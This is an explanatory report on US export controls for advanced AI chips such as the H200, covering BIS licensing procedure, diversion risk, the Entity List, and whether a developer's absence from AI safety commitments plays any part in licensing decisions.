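# Export Controls on AI Chips and Models for Developers Outside Safety Commitments

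## Export licences and AI safety commitments

Export controls are laws that determine which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, who may receive them and for what purpose. They cover weapons and also dual-use items, such as advanced AI chips, which have both civilian and military uses. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses dual-use exports under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR also apply to some products that foreign factories make with American technology.

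In recent years some AI developers have also made safety commitments, promising to test their models for dangerous capabilities and to limit and report the risks they find. Many other developers have made no such commitments, and some of them want American hardware.

Suppose a developer outside the United States that has made no safety commitment orders 5,000 Nvidia H200 chips, which AI companies use to train and run large models. The exporter has to find out whether it needs a licence, and if it does, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to decide whether to grant one. Under the US rules in force in early December 2026, it is hard to find a step in this process where the missing safety commitment would count, although it seems like something an official should weigh.

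### The parts of a licensing decision

BIS first gives each controlled product a classification and a technical description. Its main measure for AI chips is total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. TechCrunch calculated that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At that rate, one chip has roughly 16,000 TPP and the order totals roughly 80 million.

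The licence requirement also depends on the destination. BIS requires a licence to send such chips to about 40 countries, and it added five more in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). It chose the five because of the risk of diversion, in which an exported item reaches a user, place or use that the licence did not allow. A developer in a country not on the list may be able to receive the chips without a licence, whether or not it has made any commitments about its models.

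The end user is whoever will finally use the item. Here BIS looks past the name on the order form to the company's headquarters and its ultimate parent. An exporter needs a licence to supply a company based in China, Macau or another member of Country Group D:5, wherever in the world that company takes delivery. (D:5 is the EAR's group of arms-embargoed destinations. Russia, Iran and North Korea are also in it.)

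The end use is what the item is for, and the rules can treat the same customer differently depending on that use. BIS now restricts chips for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, but its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show their users.

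These four facts determine whether the exporter must apply for a licence. A separate review policy governs how BIS assesses the application. If BIS grants a licence, it usually attaches conditions on the exporter, the buyer or both.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has all of these parts in one text. The rule took effect on 15 January 2026 and applies to chips below 21,000 TPP and below 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, limits that the H200 meets. If the developer in the example is located in China, BIS will now consider the order with no presumption for or against it, provided that the exporter certifies several things:

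- American customers will not wait longer for their own orders because of the sale, and the sale will not draw factory capacity away from them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will stay at or below half of what customers in the United States have received. An order for 5,000 chips therefore presupposes at least 10,000 delivered at home, and more if other Chinese buyers have already had theirs.
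- The buyer will screen its own customers, so that barred parties cannot use the chips over a network. The exporter must also list remote users from China and seven other countries or territories.
- An independent laboratory in the United States will check the chips' performance before they ship.

An exporter faces a presumption of denial if it neither supplies the certificate nor promises it before shipment. The presumption also applies when an exporter sells the same chips to the developer's subsidiary outside China, so a developer in China can get a more favourable review than its own subsidiary abroad. None of the conditions concerns what the developer's models can do or whether anyone has tested them.

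### The scale of treatment

Between free shipment and flat refusal BIS has several intermediate settings.

| Treatment | Position of the exporter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No licence requirement | Ships without asking | AI chips for most buyers in countries off the licence list |
| Licence exception | Ships without an individual licence while stated conditions hold | Some high-bandwidth memory |
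| Presumption of approval | Must apply; BIS approves unless it finds a reason to refuse | High-bandwidth memory for a plant in China with a parent elsewhere |
| Case-by-case review | Must apply; no presumption either way | H200 chips for a buyer in China, with the certificate |
| Presumption of denial | Must apply; BIS refuses unless the applicant overcomes the presumption | H200 chips for a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad |
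| Policy of denial | BIS refuses | Chips above a country's quota under the January 2025 diffusion rule, which BIS never enforced |

High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, is the example in two rows of the table and could also illustrate the presumption of denial. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) reports that BIS began to require a licence for sending this memory to China in December 2024. BIS created an exception for some of it. It also presumed approval where neither the recipient nor its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or Country Group D:5, and denial otherwise. The rows therefore cover much the same product and differ mainly in who owns the buyer.

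BIS sorted buyers in much the same way in its controls on supercomputers and chip factories. According to EMSNow's *Correcting and Clarifying Export Controls Issued on Advanced Computing*, BIS presumed approval for end users headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries, presumed denial for goods bound for China, and reviewed the rest case by case.

A presumption of denial still allows licences to be granted, but it discourages exporters from applying. When BIS moved the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, it expected about 100 more applications a year as a result.

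Refusal lists apply to named parties instead of products. The best known is the Entity List, on which BIS places foreign parties. Exports to these parties need a licence, which BIS often refuses, and each entry has its own review policy (Holland & Knight, 2024). A government that wanted to act against developers outside the commitments would therefore have to choose a treatment from the table as well as which developers it covers. Moving a buyer from a licence exception to case-by-case review is far milder than listing it.

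### What developers have promised

Three sets of commitments matter most, and their memberships overlap less than one might expect.

The UK and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to them that day, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. According to the UK government, the companies promised accountable governance and public transparency about their approach to safety, and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot sufficiently mitigate. The UK government last revised its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in February 2025, to add organisations that had joined later.

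The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with binding law. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including help with chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over a model, according to European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. Signing the code's Safety and Security chapter is one way to show compliance, and providers that do not sign must show it by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A developer that sells such models in Europe therefore has the same legal duty whether or not it signs.

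*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Nvidia, Moonshot AI and Alibaba are not on the list, and neither is Zhipu.ai, although it signed the safety commitments in Seoul. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) places Moonshot AI and Alibaba, both Chinese companies, at the front of open-weight development, in which anyone can download the finished model. The safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers with the most advanced models, so the length of the list is a little misleading as a measure of safety commitments.

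The newest of the three is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. (President Trump ordered federal agencies that day to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", hence the phrase in recent US documents.) Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports. Each company undertook to set up four layers of control:

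1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in training and deployment, above all in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports of the other three.

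The accord creates no new legal requirement, and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, it names no common auditor or testing method. The Seoul companies promised the public some transparency, but reports under the accord go to the signatory's own board, so a licensing officer who wanted proof of performance would have to ask the company for it.

### Who is outside, and why

Developers can be missing from these lists for different reasons, and a rule that treated them all alike would be a bad one.

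*‘This is a startʼ: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord. Both companies had the text and chose not to sign, though this is less than a stated refusal. Both have signed the EU code, including its safety chapter, while Meta has signed the accord but not the code. An export rule aimed at developers that refuse safety commitments would have to specify which commitments, and almost any choice would catch at least one large American company.

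Other developers never had the choice to sign. The accord's six signatories are all American, and Trump and the executives concluded it among themselves, without laboratories in places such as Seoul or Bangalore. The EU code is easier to join, since a provider may sign at any time. Outsiders cannot read the US government's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups asked the President to publish it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects to a confidential process. If a developer could not join a commitment or read its terms, the missing signature is no evidence of how that developer behaves.

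A third group of developers signed commitments but reportedly had not fulfilled them months later. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, four major developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to provide access. They may have provided it later, so the report can't establish that they broke their word. It does show the weakness of using a signature as a licensing test, because all four developers would have passed. An official would have needed to know what each developer did after signing to tell them apart.

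Finally, a developer's home state may have no rules on AI safety. In June 2026 nearly three dozen countries signed a declaration favouring pro-growth policy over strict AI regulation, as part of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains (MLex, *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*, 2026). A developer in such a country can still make its own commitments, as Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute did in Seoul without waiting for a law. But if the US objects to the state's lack of rules, the state has to remedy it, and the US would be in an awkward position if it withheld chips from a country for lacking the kind of regulation it had just asked that country to avoid.

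### Safety commitments and security conditions

Nearly all the conditions that export officials attach to AI chips are about security, although several sound like safety requirements. The security conditions are duties to protect chips or models against theft, diversion or use by barred parties.

Two hypothetical buyers, Fortress and Candour, show the difference between meeting security conditions and testing models for safety. Fortress runs a guarded data centre, checks who owns each of its customers and can account for every chip, but it has never tested whether its newest model would help a novice make a pathogen. Candour runs that test, publishes the results and holds back models that fail. But its staff keep copies of the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, with which anyone can run it) on ordinary laptops, and it rents spare chips to whoever pays. Fortress meets the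 security conditions in the January 2026 rule, while Candour fails them and gets no credit for its testing. A government worried about smuggling would rightly prefer Fortress, but Fortress is the greater concern if the worry is what a lawful owner might build and release.

Security and safety duties support each other. Someone who steals a model's weights can run them without the developer's safeguards, so poor security can undo good safety work. This is a reason to want both, but it doesn't mean that fulfilling one duty fulfils the other.

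Export controls and AI safety commitments are easy to confuse because they use similar terms. "Independent testing" in the January 2026 rule means a laboratory's measurement of a chip's speed and memory, whereas the auditors in the White House accord are to assess a company's controls on its models. The EU chapter has both "safety" and "security" in its title. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including the UK, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration, agreeing to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. The declaration is an agreement between states about security, so a country's signature does not show whether a buyer there tests its models.

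### Whether any rule names the missing commitment

No published US export rule on AI chips now in force appears to name refusal of safety commitments as a ground for denial. The January 2026 conditions cover supply, customer screening, physical security and chip specifications. In the November 2026 rule, BIS relies on headquarters, ownership and the risk of diversion. BIS came closest to a safety condition in January 2025, when it promised chips and models to those who would accept "certain safety and security mitigations" (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025). The conditions it then described concerned the safe storage of models and the diversion of chips, and BIS has since rescinded the rule.

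Signing a safety commitment does not protect a developer from export controls. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic, a signatory of the EU code, to obtain licences before giving any foreign person its two most advanced models, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that governments let a company accumulate the chips for a frontier training run only if it submits to safety oversight. States without a certified regulatory regime would lose the right to import advanced chips. Belfield presents this as a possible next step that may take years or decades.

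The most important limit on this claim is the agencies' discretion. BIS and the other reviewing agencies decide each case on the whole file, and nothing in the January rule forbids them to hold a poor safety record against a buyer. The published rules would not show whether they had done so. The federal framework for frontier models is unpublished, so outsiders also cannot check whether participating in it affects other government decisions. The evidence comes only from the United States, and the claim may not hold for other governments, which license exports under their own rules. The US rules may also change, since the November rule is interim and BIS is taking comments on it until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

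## Case-by-case review and the risk of diversion

BIS and the departments that advise it have wide discretion in case-by-case review, but they must follow a fixed procedure with a nominal 90-day limit. Suppose the developer ordering 5,000 H200 chips is in China and has made no safety commitment. Its exporter has supplied the certificate that the January 2026 rule requires, so the application starts with no presumption of denial.

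### From filing to decision

The exporter applies through SNAP-R, BIS's online licensing system. The application describes the chips, their quantity and value, the intended use, and every party to the sale: the purchaser, any intermediary, the consignee who takes delivery, and the end user. The exporter attaches the certificate and its supporting data, or promises to provide them before shipment.

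*Part 750* of the EAR sets out how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processes applications. BIS has nine days from registering an application to check the classification, ask for missing papers, and either decide the case itself or refer it to other departments. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application they choose. BIS controls AI chips partly for regional stability, a main concern of Defense and State, while Energy looks mostly at nuclear risks. The first H200 applications went to inter-agency review, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025).

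Each department then has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must state its reasons and cite both a statute and a regulation. If it sends nothing in that time, BIS treats it as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case climbs a ladder of committees:

| Stage | Who decides | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
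| First processing | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations | Defense, Energy, State | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair | 14, then 5 to appeal | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11, then 5 to appeal | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board, chaired by the Secretary of Commerce | Majority vote | 11, then 5 to appeal to the President | 90 |

A Senate-confirmed presidential appointee must sign the first appeal, and the head of the dissenting department must sign the later ones. Every appeal to the two upper committees must again cite a statute and a regulation. An official with a general unease about a developer's safety record would therefore need to find a legal basis for it and then persuade the department head to sign.

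Review can take much longer than 90 days, because the clock stops while the applicant answers questions or considers proposed conditions, and while the State Department seeks another government's assurance about the end use. It also stops for a pre-licence check, in which US officials establish who the recipient is and whether the application describes it truthfully. If the end user or its government prevents the check, BIS takes that into account when deciding the case.

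Conditions usually come from the departments' recommendations, and BIS presents them to the applicant before it issues the licence. The exporter must then send them in writing to the parties they bind, and collect signed acknowledgments if the licence requires them. A licence normally lasts four years and covers only the goods, uses and parties in the application. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke it without notice, and a false statement in the application makes the licence void from the day of issue. The conditions lapse if BIS later stops requiring a licence for the goods. A safety condition attached to a chip licence would lapse too, even if the developer's models had become more dangerous since the licence was issued.

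When BIS decides that it intends to deny a license application, it must notify the applicant within five days and give the statutory and regulatory basis. It also gives its specific reasons, as far as national security and foreign policy permit, and any changes that would lead it to reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its mind, the denial becomes final on the 45th day after the notice, and the applicant then has 45 days to appeal.

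### Evidence of diversion risk

A company that can lawfully buy servers with advanced AI chips has an obvious temptation to resell them, because the reward for diversion can be large. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports, citing an unnamed source, that a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) at the end of October 2026, roughly three times its price a year earlier.

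Reviewers usually begin with the buyer's ownership, because it is the easiest fact to check and the rules give it the most weight. But ownership is a rough guide to diversion, because it shows who could direct the buyer to pass the chips on but not whether anyone would.

The buyer's past conduct is more direct evidence. BIS considers each party's reliability and any intelligence about that party, and the January policy does not cover sales involving a party on the Entity List.

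Many chips pass through distributors. Friling Law's *Semiconductor Export Controls In 2026* (2026) points out that a distributor's address may not establish where the goods will end up. Its warning signs include a customer who won't identify the installation site, specifications that don't fit the customer's stated business, and unexplained intermediaries or payment arrangements. Friling Law adds that a warning sign doesn't by itself establish that someone committed a crime. The exporter still has to resolve it before shipping.

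Reviewers also look at the site and at the buyer's own customers. Someone could remove chips from a badly guarded building, and a data centre can also rent its chips to a barred company over a network. The rental risk is easier to assess for a buyer that runs only its own models than for one with thousands of cloud customers.

Finally, reviewers can consider the destination country's record of diversion. In November 2026, BIS singled out five countries for their diversion risk. Reviewers can infer little about a particular buyer from its country's record, so the record works best as a starting estimate of risk that they can raise or lower with evidence about the buyer.

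A buyer's signed promise carries limited weight. Under the EAR, an exporter "knows" of a violation if it is aware of a high probability of one. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) still advises exporters to obtain written assurances from buyers, but notes that in recent enforcement cases such assurances didn't outweigh red flags suggesting they were false. A safety commitment is also a company's promise about itself, so the same caution would apply to a developer that offered one as proof that it could be trusted.

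### The January 2026 rule in full

To get case-by-case review, the exporter must show that the chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. This requirement excludes chips designed only for export. The chip must also fall within the rule's limits on performance and memory bandwidth, as the H200 does.

The certificate has nine parts. Five of them cover the familiar conditions on US supply, the cap on shipments to China and Macau, customer screening, remote users and laboratory testing. (The remote users to be listed are those in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or with an ultimate parent there.) The other four are these:

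- The exporter reports how many units it has shipped to US customers, gives the chip's technical specifications, and explains any change to them since launch.
- It confirms that the chips are not for a military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical-weapon or biological-weapon use or user, that no barred party takes part in the sale, and that none will get remote access.
- If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter verifies additional undertakings about barred users and trained models.
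- It describes the physical security at the buyer's site.

The cap limits shipments to China to half of US shipments. BIS's introduction to the rule counts units of the product, while the binding text counts total processing performance, from the chip's US launch to the date of the application. The two measures give the same result for a single model with fixed performance. Under the cap, China can receive at most one third of the chips sold in the two markets together, a stricter limit than Morgan Lewis suggests when it describes the cap as ensuring that at least half of the supply serves the US market.

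The exporter must describe the site's physical security, but the rule sets no minimum standard, so an accurate description of a poorly guarded building would satisfy it. BIS could still refuse the licence after reading the description, and it has reserved the right to confirm the certificate's contents by any method it thinks appropriate.

The testing requirement is much more precise. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test there, and have no owner in Macau or Country Group D:5. It may earn nothing from the sale except its fee. It may test a sample from each batch if it chooses the sample itself. It must certify that the chips' performance does not exceed the specifications in the application. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and the exporter then loses case-by-case review until it finds another.

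The undertakings for buyers that sell AI as a service go further than the rest of the rule, because they apply to models as well as chips. Such a buyer must keep barred parties from using the chips and from remotely using any algorithm trained on them. It also must not transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to any end user not disclosed in the licence, unless BIS authorises the transfer. Read literally, this last condition would stop the buyer from publishing an open-weight model, since anyone could download it. But these are all security conditions, which a buyer can meet without ever testing its models.

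The new policy covers only direct exports from the United States. BIS still presumes denial for shipments to China from any third country. Because TSMC manufactures the H200 in Taiwan, Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States first, where they incur a 25% tariff that the White House announced on 14 January 2026. Morgan Lewis notes that the tariff exempts chips for US data centres, research and several other domestic uses, so it falls mainly on chips bound for export.

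### Licences and shipments since January

Nvidia told Chinese clients in December 2025 that it would send 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from existing stock by mid-February, Reuters reported. As of 25 February 2026, it had a licence for a small number of chips but no revenue from them, and it didn't know whether China would let them in, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive at the time, said in March that the company had Chinese orders and clearance from the US and Chinese governments.

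By May the Commerce Department had reportedly cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com and Lenovo. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* gives a limit of 75,000 chips but doesn't make clear whether it applied to each company or to all ten together. Nvidia had delivered none. The buyers had held back after guidance from the Chinese government, which was reportedly worried that chips passing through US territory, where Washington could inspect and tax them, might contain hidden vulnerabilities.

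CNA reported that by November several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's approval to enter the mainland. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that Hong Kong is part of China for US export purposes. If the chips in Hong Kong left the United States under licence, the US has already made its decision on them and Beijing is holding them back.

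Nvidia's own figures are firmer, but they are hard to reconcile with the stockpile. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, which include the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) warns against reading this as H200 revenue alone. Even if it were all H200 revenue, $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Either most of the stockpile came from other quarters, Nvidia had not yet booked the sales, or the two unnamed people behind the stockpile figure were wrong.

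On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that she gave no reason, and Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* adds that she did not say whether the halt would be permanent.

These licences are also some evidence of how BIS treats developers outside the commitments. The Commerce Department reportedly cleared Alibaba, which has not signed the EU code. BIS does not publish licences, so it is unclear whether the review considered Alibaba's safety record, but not having signed the code did not prevent approval.

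### The arguments over the January rule

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the rule in a BIS press release, saying that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, President Trump spoke of jobs, manufacturing and benefits to taxpayers. Huang argued that Chinese chipmakers will take over the Chinese market if American companies leave it.

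The strategic version of Huang's argument is that a ban speeds up Chinese chip design. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes officials who came to agree. They hoped that selling an older generation, while withholding the newest, would slow China's push for independence without giving up the American lead. Beijing seems to have reasoned along the same lines, because it restricted imports and told companies to favour Chinese processors for running models. Those steps support the officials' view of the incentives, but they also gave the policy little chance to work.

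Opponents of the sales can point out that the H200 is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, which Nvidia designed for China, and that Chinese companies had not matched it when the policy changed, according to Reuters. Tom's Hardware considers it fully capable of training modern large models. The previous administration had banned such sales because of concerns about the chips' military use.

BIS made much the same case ten months later, when it warned in its November 2026 rule on remote access that large amounts of computing power can support work on weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The rule treats more than about 750 H200s as a significant volume for a Chinese company to rent, while several Chinese companies have reportedly obtained about 10,000 each, some 13 times as many. The two policies are formally consistent, since each requires a licence and provides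 for case-by-case review. But if BIS is right about the danger of renting, it needs a good reason for approving purchases on that scale, and the conditions on supply and chip speed don't provide one. The strongest reply is that licensed chips are easier to trace than rented ones because they sit at a known site with a named user.

Neither camp's main arguments depend on whether the buyer tests its models.

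### Refusal as evidence

The EAR treat one kind of refusal as evidence of diversion. Under the November rule, a data centre that cannot or will not give enough information about its customers raises a red flag, which the exporter must resolve before shipping, according to National Law Review. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also describes the provision as creating a warning sign. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) goes further, describing it as a presumption that the exporter knows of a prohibited use. The inference is sensible on either reading, because the missing information is about who will use the chips.

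A refusal to make safety commitments is much weaker evidence, because those commitments concern how a developer tests and releases its models. Still, a company that resists outside scrutiny of its models might also resist scrutiny of its data centre, and one that keeps poor records of its tests might keep poor records of its hardware. But honest developers also refuse for ordinary reasons, such as cost, secrecy or dislike of the terms, and a deliberate smuggler would have good reason to sign, since signing takes little effort and looks good in an application.

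Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of buyers like this one would divert their chips, and that a diverter is twice as likely as an honest buyer to refuse safety commitments. Nobody has measured either figure. On these assumptions, a refusal would double the odds of diversion from 1:19 to 2:19, raising the reviewer's estimate of the probability from 5% to about 9.5%.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 buyers are diverters and the other 950 are honest. If 40% of the diverters and 20% of the honest buyers refuse to sign, there will be 210 refusers, of whom 20 are diverters and 190 are honest. If BIS denied all 210, it would turn away between nine and ten honest buyers for every diverter it stopped, and the 30 diverters who had signed would still get their chips. With 5% of buyers diverting, the share of refusers who are diverters (9.5%) depends only on the two-to-one ratio between the refusal rates, but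 the number of diverters who still get chips depends on the rates themselves.

At a 9.5% chance of diversion, denying a buyer who refuses is worthwhile only if one diversion does more than 9.5 times the harm of denying one honest buyer. For an average buyer, the threshold is 19 times. A reviewer who puts the harm at 12 times would approve an average buyer but deny one who refuses, so the refusal could decide the case. A reviewer who puts it at 30 times should deny both, so the refusal would not affect the decision.

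That comparison leaves out the option of checking first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pre-licence check catches 80% of diverters and wrongly flags 10% of honest buyers. Among the 210 refusers, it would flag 16 diverters and 19 honest buyers, a group with a diversion risk of about 46%. The 175 who passed would include only four diverters, a risk of about 2.3%, which is below the 5% at which the reviewer started. Even the reviewer who puts the harm at 30 times could now approve the buyers who passed, because the break-even figure for them is about 43. A doubling of the risk may well justify spending an official's time on a site visit, but it is a poor reason to deny the licence without one.

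The ratio of two to one may also be too high. Many developers outside the commitments never had a chance to join, so a reviewer can learn nothing from their missing signatures. A reviewer can also count the same fact twice. If most refusers among the applicants are Chinese-owned, and the reviewer has already raised the estimate because of ownership, the refusal adds less than it would on its own. And if BIS began to reward signatures, diverters would sign more often and the ratio would fall towards one, the point at which refusal is no longer evidence of diversion.

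### Unsafe development by the buyer itself

Fortress, the hypothetical buyer with the guarded data centre and the untested models, would pass every check for diversion. But even if a reviewer were certain that it would keep all 5,000 chips and use them only to train its own commercial models, as its licence allows, the concern that its next model might help a novice make a pathogen would be just as strong. Better evidence about diversion can't confirm or rule out that risk.

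The reviewer would need another ground for denial, and the existing text offers little. The certificate excludes chips for a biological-weapons use or user, but Fortress is ordering them to train a commercial product, even if a stranger might later misuse it. The reviewer might rely on the rule's broad national-security purposes. BIS would still have to cite a statute and a regulation, although it could withhold its specific reasons where national security required.

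Treating the problem as diversion would also lead to the wrong remedy. When BIS intends to deny a licence, it has to name any changes that would make it reconsider. If BIS cited diversion, Fortress could offer more guards, tighter customer screening and more frequent inventories, and its models would remain untested. Fortress would know to start testing only if BIS named the missing tests, and BIS would need a regulation that made those tests relevant to the licence.

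## Lists of buyers who are refused

When BIS denies a licence, it stops one exporter from making one sale. To deter every supplier from selling to a developer, it can put the developer on a published list, so exporters know before they quote a price that BIS will probably refuse a licence.

The most important of these lists for AI companies is the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first published it in February 1997 to warn exporters about organisations that might pass goods to weapons of mass destruction programmes, according to its *Entity List FAQs* (2016). A rule issued in August 2008 extended the list to anyone acting against US national security or foreign policy interests (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2008). Most of the AI listings below are based on that broader criterion.

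### The standard and the vote

*§ 744.11* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations sets the legal test for listing a foreign party. BIS needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the party has been involved in activities contrary to U.S. national security or foreign policy interests, is involved in them now, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. This standard is much lower than the one for a criminal conviction. Because a significant risk is enough, BIS can act before the party has done anything wrong. The activities need not involve American goods.

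The section gives five examples of such activities:

- supporting terrorists;
- strengthening the armed forces of a state that sponsors terrorism;
- making, servicing or transferring conventional weapons in ways that harm US interests;
- obstructing an end-use check, whether by refusing it, giving false information or stalling;
- other conduct that creates a risk of breaking the EAR, if it is worrying enough that officials want to review sales in advance.

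The listed grounds are only examples, and the regulation separately includes the protection of human rights among foreign policy interests. A company can also be listed through no fault of its own, for instance because its government keeps blocking inspections. BIS can list an address without naming anyone there, but it is not allowed to list a US person.

The decision is made by an End-User Review Committee of the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, joined by the Treasury where appropriate. According to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a copy of the regulation from August 2026, any member may propose a name, and the committee votes within 30 days unless all members agree to wait. Adding a name takes a majority, while removing or changing one takes a unanimous vote. When four departments vote, three are therefore enough to list a company, and any one can block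 its removal at this stage. A department that loses may appeal through the same committees that settle licence disputes, and finally to the President. Those higher committees decide by majority, so a lone holdout can delay a removal without necessarily preventing it.

Each entry states which items need a licence and how BIS will review applications. Many entries cover everything subject to the EAR, while others cover only some items. The most common review policy is a presumption of denial, and licence exceptions are almost never available. For some parties, the requirement also covers foreign-made products that depend on American technology, which matters for AI chips because factories in Taiwan make many of them.

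A listed company can ask the committee to remove it by writing to the chair in English with reasons and evidence. BIS reviews the request internally before the committee's 30 days begin. BIS may remove a company that has stopped the activity and is unlikely to resume it, or that no longer poses a significant risk. The written answer is final, and the company cannot appeal it under the EAR, although an exporter can appeal a refused licence. If the committee agrees to a removal, the restrictions continue until BIS publishes it.

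### Other US restrictions on buyers

People often speak of all these measures as blacklists, but an exporter's position under them varies a good deal.

| Measure | Whom it covers | What an exporter can do |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Named foreign parties, and some addresses | Apply for a licence, usually against a presumption of denial |
| Denied Persons List | Persons whose export privileges BIS has withdrawn by order | Nothing that the order forbids |
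| Military end-user rules | Military users and uses in certain countries | Apply for a licence |
| Unverified List | Parties on whom BIS could not complete an end-use check | Resolve the warning sign before shipping |
| Country embargo | Nearly everyone in the destination | Apply, with a chance mostly for humanitarian and similar goods |

Only the Denied Persons List is an absolute ban in practice. Anyone who goes ahead with dealings that a denial order forbids commits a violation. The list can also include Americans.

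The military end-user rules depend on what the buyer does, so an exporter can need a licence for a buyer who isn't on any list. According to eCFR's *Part 744*, the rules cover a specified set of items for China, Burma, Cambodia, Nicaragua and Venezuela, and everything subject to the EAR for Russia and Belarus. A full embargo restricts much more than the arms embargo on China, under which BIS can still license H200 sales.

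### AI developers and computing firms on the list

BIS listed Zhipu and several of its subsidiaries in January 2025, saying that Zhipu's AI research advanced China's military modernisation. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis and would not materially affect its business, and it released a new flagship model, GLM-4.5, that July. The release is weak evidence about the effect of the listing, because a developer can train for some time on chips it already owns or rents. Zhipu had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul less than eight months before it was listed, and BIS did not accuse it of breaking them.

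The stated reasons in other cases are much the same. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* reports that in October 2023 BIS listed 13 entities for their work on AI and advanced chips and restricted chip factories anywhere from supplying listed parties. BIS listed four more Chinese companies in April 2024. BusinessLive's *Four Chinese firms added to US export blacklist* (2024) reports that an export enforcement official told a Senate subcommittee the companies had been supplying AI chips to China's military modernisation programmes, but the published notice gave no detail.

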